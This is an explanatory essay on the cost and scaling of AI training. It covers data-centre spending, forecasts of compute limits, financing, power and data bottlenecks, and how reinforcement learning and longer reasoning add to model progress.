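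Throughout the expansion, the cost stays at about $38 million per megawatt, which matches the $38 billion of up-front spending that Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives for a typical one-gigawatt data centre. Power is therefore a convenient guide to cost. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. If the cost per megawatt stayed the same, the cost of the largest site grew at that rate too, close to the 2.5-fold annual growth in cluster cost that Cottier and colleagues found for earlier models.

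Computing power at the largest site has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, because newer chips do more work per watt.

The world's total supply of AI computing power has also grown quickly. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later reported, in October 2026, that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

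### Final runs, experiments and serving users

AI companies' spending has grown even faster than the cost of the largest runs. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It had spent $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

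Some of Anthropic's cost increase came from paying more for the same computation. The company told investors that computing capacity costs significantly more under short-term contracts than under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Short-term capacity cost it about $5 billion in the third quarter, roughly half of the total, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

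Only a small part of R&D compute spending goes to the final runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had disclosed their research spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
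| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's compute, using a range of utilisation rates and chip rental prices, so the percentages are uncertain. The percentages are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

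A company that follows others should need fewer experiments and be able to spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. This is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai. However, much of MiniMax's higher share comes from its video models. Without them, the share would be about 12 percent, which is somewhat too low because it still includes the research behind those models.

Serving users takes another large part of the computing budget. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending lists $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for running models. If a tenth of the research compute went to final runs, as at OpenAI, those runs made up about 6 percent of the total. A company's computing bill can therefore quadruple without its largest run becoming more expensive.

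### The warning of 2020

For years, researchers have expected cost to limit scaling. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,058 papers on tasks such as image recognition and translation, and concluded that the computation needed for further progress along current lines would rapidly become "technically and economically prohibitive".

Thompson and colleagues based part of their argument on theory. The error of a statistical estimate falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes at least four times as much data. They assumed that a neural network needs more parameters than data points, so it would also need at least four times as many parameters. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times data, it would rise at least 16-fold.

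Real systems did much worse. In image recognition, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 times (2⁹) as much compute. The 95 percent interval for the exponent was 7 to 13.9. Much of the extra compute came from using more chips for longer, which raises costs almost in proportion.

Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would continue to depend on large increases in compute, but they wrongly treated costs in the millions of dollars as close to a limit. Companies could pay far more once they had products to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). At the August 2026 rate, a training run costing $1 billion would take less than four days of their combined revenue.

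The warning was also conditional, since Thompson and colleagues expected high costs to push researchers towards more efficient methods. Researchers did find such methods, but developers used them for larger runs instead of smaller ones.

### The forecast that chips would run out

In *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) made a more precise forecast by calculating how long the 3.4-month doubling time from OpenAI's 2018 analysis could last.

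At Google's cloud prices, a model on this trend would cost $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than the annual GDP of the United States by June 2026. Even if the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still exceed GDP by May 2027.

The supply of chips would run out sooner. Lohn and Musser assumed that data centres received 35 million accelerators a year, and that each lasted three years and could perform 163 trillion useful FLOP per second. By December 2025, a single model that followed the trend would need all of those chips for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay that date only to December 2026, because a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings.

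The assumption about chips was fairly accurate. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips provide roughly half the capacity Lohn and Musser assumed, which is well within their tenfold margin.

The compute used in the largest training runs did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. If it had, the largest run would have used about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP by September 2026, 10,000 times the estimate for Astra. Lohn and Musser had predicted that the trend would break within two or three years and suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied.

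Lohn and Musser expected developers to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications and less on large increases in compute, but the compute of the largest models still grew about 3.6-fold a year between GPT-3 and Astra. Some experts also doubted that developers could spread transformers over many more chips than they already had. The largest example Lohn and Musser described used 4,480 GPUs, and OpenAI later trained Astra on more than 100,000.

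Their shorter-range estimate was much better. They calculated that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which they called GPT-4, would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4 is about half that.

### Money

Developers can now borrow amounts that would have seemed implausible in 2020. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $35 billion of this pays for TPUs, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. The other $15 billion pays for five data centres.

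Suppliers made much of this borrowing possible. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, promised to cover most lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders with that protection and first claim on repayment accepted 5.75 percent interest, while those with neither wanted 8.5 percent. Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on growth in the near term.

This depends on revenue continuing to grow. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after rising 144 percent in the second, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that the company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter level. Hutcheson also wrote in August, before November's reports that financing had become more expensive.

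In November, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough to build about 1.5 gigawatts of data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* describes how the world's total supply of AI compute limits the growth of the largest labs. OpenAI and Anthropic used only about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. If they started with 20 percent and grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would have about 80 percent within five years. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of new chips have grown since 2024, they would reach that share in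 about three years.

Once the largest training runs can no longer take a growing share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. The industry would have to increase its spending about threefold each year to maintain fourfold annual growth with chips that improve 30 percent a year. Epoch AI suggests that spending could be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Threefold growth would bring this to about $9 trillion in 2029 and $27 trillion in 2030, not far below the current annual output of the United States. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

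This argument is stronger than the earlier forecasts because it starts from a much higher level of spending. Lohn and Musser's 3.4-month doubling trend could slow greatly and still allow a thousandfold increase in compute. Spending on AI hardware and data centres is already close to 1 percent of world output, so threefold annual growth could last only a few more years.

### Power, chips and data

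The largest data centres can already use as much power as a city. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which it runs for Anthropic, can supply 1,037 megawatts to its computers, while San Diego uses about 800 on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. At $38 million per megawatt, the site would cost about $86 billion.

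Going by those two sites, record power will take about 16 months to double, up from ten months recently. Builders could still enlarge other sites or finish new ones by then. They can also avoid some delays in getting power from the grid. To supply Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner.

Training runs may soon need sites of this size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected in late 2025 that, if the trend continued, the largest run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A cluster that large, built with hardware like that in Colossus 2, would need about 2.1 gigawatts of power and cost around $80 billion. More efficient chips would lower both figures, and a developer could split the run between sites if the links between them were fast enough.

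In 2025 the bottlenecks in chip supply were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the memory itself, according to Epoch AI. Memory made up 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Supply can still grow quickly. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

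The supply of text is a less definite limit. Training datasets for language models have tripled in size each year since 2010, and developers may eventually run out of high-quality human writing, according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems*. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, the text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text.

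If OpenAI had used all of Astra's compute for pretraining by that rule, it would have needed about 56 trillion tokens, over four times the 13 trillion that Our World in Data gives for GPT-4. Developers can repeat text, rewrite it or use more compute for reinforcement learning, so a shortage of text would probably make additional compute less useful before it stopped growth.

### What a slowdown would do to progress

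If spending on the largest run stopped growing, its compute could still increase as chips improved. At 49 percent a year, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years, compared with less than a year and a half if compute grew fivefold each year. The same improvement from scale would therefore take about four times as long.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow as well if its gains depend on scale. According to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM raises the measured gain by 59 to 73 percent a year when compute grows 4.1-fold annually, but by only 14 to 17 percent when compute grows 49 percent annually. Even if researchers remained just as inventive, the value of their existing inventions would grow more slowly.

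Innovation could slow too, since researchers need compute to test ideas at the sizes where those ideas matter. Barnett's estimates suggest the effect would be uneven, because researchers could have developed about half of 36 recent innovations with very little compute. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to end suddenly. Even with constant spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, and the chips available would keep improving.

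Companies could also make their largest runs bigger for a while without spending more overall. If final runs take only a tenth of research compute, a company could double that share by cutting everything else by about 11 percent. Going much further would mean giving up many of the experiments that produce better algorithms.

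## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the progress in language models since 2024 has come from work done after pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make those steps more effective, and users can let such a model reason for longer on hard questions. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can both improve a model without changing its pretraining, so they are a good test of the claim that scale drove progress.

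### Learning from answers a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Maths and programming suit this method because software can check a final answer or run code.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. In each step of their standard setup, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 48 problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per solution. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The software then compared each solution with the others for the same problem:

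advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 solutions

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. The update makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

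Reinforcement learning is an expensive way to train a model. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token of text, while in reinforcement learning it gets a single right-or-wrong signal for thousands of tokens of reasoning. Reinforcement learning also uses most of its hardware to write solutions, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. In a typical run on 80 GB200s, 64 chips wrote solutions and 16 updated the model.

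### A scaling curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured how often the model solved 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, and fitted this curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours. M is the amount that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their largest run, the ceiling was 0.645, M was 10,909 GPU-hours and B was 1.70, which gives:

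| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The whole run cost roughly $230,000 at the GB200 ownership cost of about $2.27 an hour, and the second half of that spending produced only 5 percent of the gain. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the rest.

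Using more compute for longer outputs or a larger model raised the ceiling. Increasing the output limit from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to benefit from scale in pretraining rather than replace it.

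Better algorithms also raised the ceiling. An early version of the method levelled off at 0.52 because the software that wrote solutions and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different probabilities. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling to 0.61. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of extra compute would have brought the uncorrected version to that level, which counts against the idea that scale is sufficient. But when Khatri and colleagues removed this correction from their finished method, the ceiling hardly changed, so other improvements had made it largely redundant for that model.

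It is less clear how far such curves can be trusted. Khatri and colleagues tested their main prediction only over a doubling of compute, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that fitted curves were more reliable for some training problems and test subjects than for others. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and Microsoft AI's report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model (2026) both describe log-linear gains, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. These results may still fit Khatri and colleagues' curve, because its middle section is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale.

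### A curve for longer reasoning

A transformer does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, however hard the question. To do more computation on a hard problem, it has to write more tokens, which it can then use as working notes.

OpenAI published charts of both kinds of scaling when it announced o1, using AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The philosopher Toby Ord compared them. Accuracy rises from about 20 to 80 percent when the model uses 100 times as much compute per question, so roughly

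accuracy ≈ 20 + 30 × log₁₀(reasoning compute ÷ starting amount)

Each tenfold increase in the amount of reasoning adds 30 percentage points to accuracy in this range. For reinforcement learning, 100 times the compute raised accuracy only from about 33 to 66 percent, or about 16 points per tenfold increase. Ord concludes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning.

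These curves describe one developer's models on one kind of test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, calls the data on reinforcement learning thin.

### Progress without much more training compute

Anson Ho observed in Epoch AI's newsletter that models kept improving over a year without much growth in training compute. That is hard to explain if scale was the only important cause of progress.

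Estimates for the largest runs are consistent with Ho's observation. At an assumed 40 percent utilisation, Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours come to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, released 14 months later, used about 2.7 times as much compute, well below the usual fivefold growth per year. OpenAI had meanwhile made GPT-5 by using a smaller model and focusing on training after pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

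Progress sped up over roughly the same period. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that its capabilities index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Reasoning models probably explain only part of the acceleration, since the estimated turning point came five months before o1 was released.

The speedup also depended on the subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it in three measures that concentrate on programming and maths, where reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure showed no speedup. It was based on WeirdML, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. However, WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change.

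### The tenfold estimate

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining would have produced the same improvement as reasoning training. They fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. They then found the compute at which the curve matched o1's score and divided it by that of GPT-4o, the model on which OpenAI had probably based o1.

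On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the pretraining compute. Estimates for other models and two maths tests ranged from no gain to a 100-fold gain, with a central value of about tenfold. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train than the models they were based on. Even at 20 percent, the net saving was about eightfold.

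Ho and Berg thought this gain was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make that doubtful, because they imply that the transformer gave a gain of several hundredfold at the scale of 2023. That figure relies on a long extrapolation.

The tenfold figure could be too low. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute and understates how much compute a given improvement in score is worth. On the other hand, Ho and Berg chose benchmarks with answers that are easy to check, which favours reasoning models. About a tenth of the wider set of benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing.

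### Reasoning as another use of computation

A defender of the scale argument can reply that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are also ways to use more computation. This is clearest for longer reasoning. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training. Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens even without its extended thinking mode, and that mode multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. With the mode on, it wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer as Claude 3.5.

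A developer could instead have pretrained a model with ten times the compute. By Chinchilla's proportions, that model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so it would use about 3.2 times as much computation per token. The reasoning model would therefore use roughly 6 to 19 times as much computation per answer as the larger model.

Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to extended thinking, which for a tenfold gain means about 3.2-fold from each. In a version of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* on his website, Ord instead attributes most of the initial gain to longer reasoning. The two effects are hard to separate because training teaches a model to make good use of extra tokens.

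Developers have published little about how much compute reinforcement learning takes. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on it for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. By November 2025, people on social media were claiming that companies were spending more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, but Ho finds too little public data to estimate a trend.

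The low starting point helps explain how models improved without much growth in total compute. Suppose a developer keeps pretraining the same and repeatedly increases reinforcement learning tenfold from R1-Zero's share:

| Reinforcement learning ÷ pretraining | Total ÷ pretraining | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 1.04 | – |
| 0.375 | 1.38 | 1.3-fold |
| 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.5-fold |
| 37.5 | 38.5 | 8.1-fold |

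The first tenfold increase barely changes the size of the run, but the third makes it about eight times as large. Some of the progress that seemed to come without scale therefore came from rapidly scaling a small part of training. Ord expects that such increases will soon become impractical and that most further gains from this approach will then require longer reasoning and higher running costs. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so the higher costs may not last.

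The scale argument can explain the growth in reinforcement learning after o1, but not the method itself. Until developers knew how to train a model to reason at length, they had no comparable way to use more computation to get better answers.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it can already produce, more of the credit belongs to pretraining. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If it has a probability p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts is

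1 − (1 − p)^N

Cheng and colleagues trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 48,000 maths problems. Most often, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In these cases, the model solved some problems more reliably but no longer solved others that it had occasionally solved before.

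The result was the opposite on a puzzle called BoxNet. Training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt, and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts. So training can also extend the range of problems that a model solves within a realistic number of attempts.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16. This is only weak evidence of new strategies, because a sample of 16 answers has a 72 percent chance of missing a strategy that the original model uses 2 percent of the time.

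### Sutskever's three ages

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-developer of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He expected another age of research from 2026. He thought scaling models up 100-fold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. He also said that reinforcement learning produces relatively little learning for the compute it uses, and that models generalise less well than one would expect from their benchmark scores.

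Sutskever has a stake in this view, since he runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that has raised $3 billion and is betting on research. His periods also do not match the growth in compute, which was faster in the age of research. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew about 5.3-fold a year between AlexNet and GPT-3, and 3.6-fold a year between GPT-3 and Astra. The periods make more sense as a description of strategy, because after GPT-3 companies had a method they could expect to improve by making it larger.

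Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is some evidence that research can reduce the compute a model needs. Meta spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods and data, and estimates from small models that it can now match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta also penalised long reasoning during reinforcement learning. On some tests the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its answers again.

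But Meta described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder" and was already developing larger models. Microsoft described its pretraining as a simple scaling approach, though it relied on experiments to improve the model's design and data. OpenAI trained Astra with a record amount of compute, and the leading companies' spending on compute kept growing several-fold a year. The evidence from 2026 suggests that research has become more important but that scaling has not ended.

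Sutskever's prediction about a hundredfold increase remains untested. Astra used only about three times as much compute as Grok 4 is estimated to have used, and xAI had released Grok 4 before the interview.

### Thirteen times cheaper to use

The price of using models has fallen much faster than the price of computation. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

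In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye calculate that the price fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year. That is much faster than the average, partly because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. The typical rate is 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

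Other measures show prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a five- to tenfold fall each year and attributed it to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality and found that they roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's figures describe prices across the market, while Roodman followed whichever model reached a fixed score most cheaply.

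None of these figures measures the cost of training. The cost of a benchmark question is the number of tokens the model processes and writes times the price of each. That price depends on the model's size, the efficiency of the chips and the seller's profit or loss. A company has to recover its training costs somehow, but the amount per question depends on how much people use the model. A training run costing $490 million, like Grok 4's, adds about 5 cents to each of 10 billion answers, or about 0.05 cents to each of a trillion.

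Spending more on training can even lower the cost of using a model. By Hoffmann's formula, for example, a 15-billion-parameter model could match GPT-3's loss. A model a quarter of its size could reach the same loss with about 11 times as much text. The smaller model would take nearly three times as much compute to train, but only a quarter as much to produce each token.
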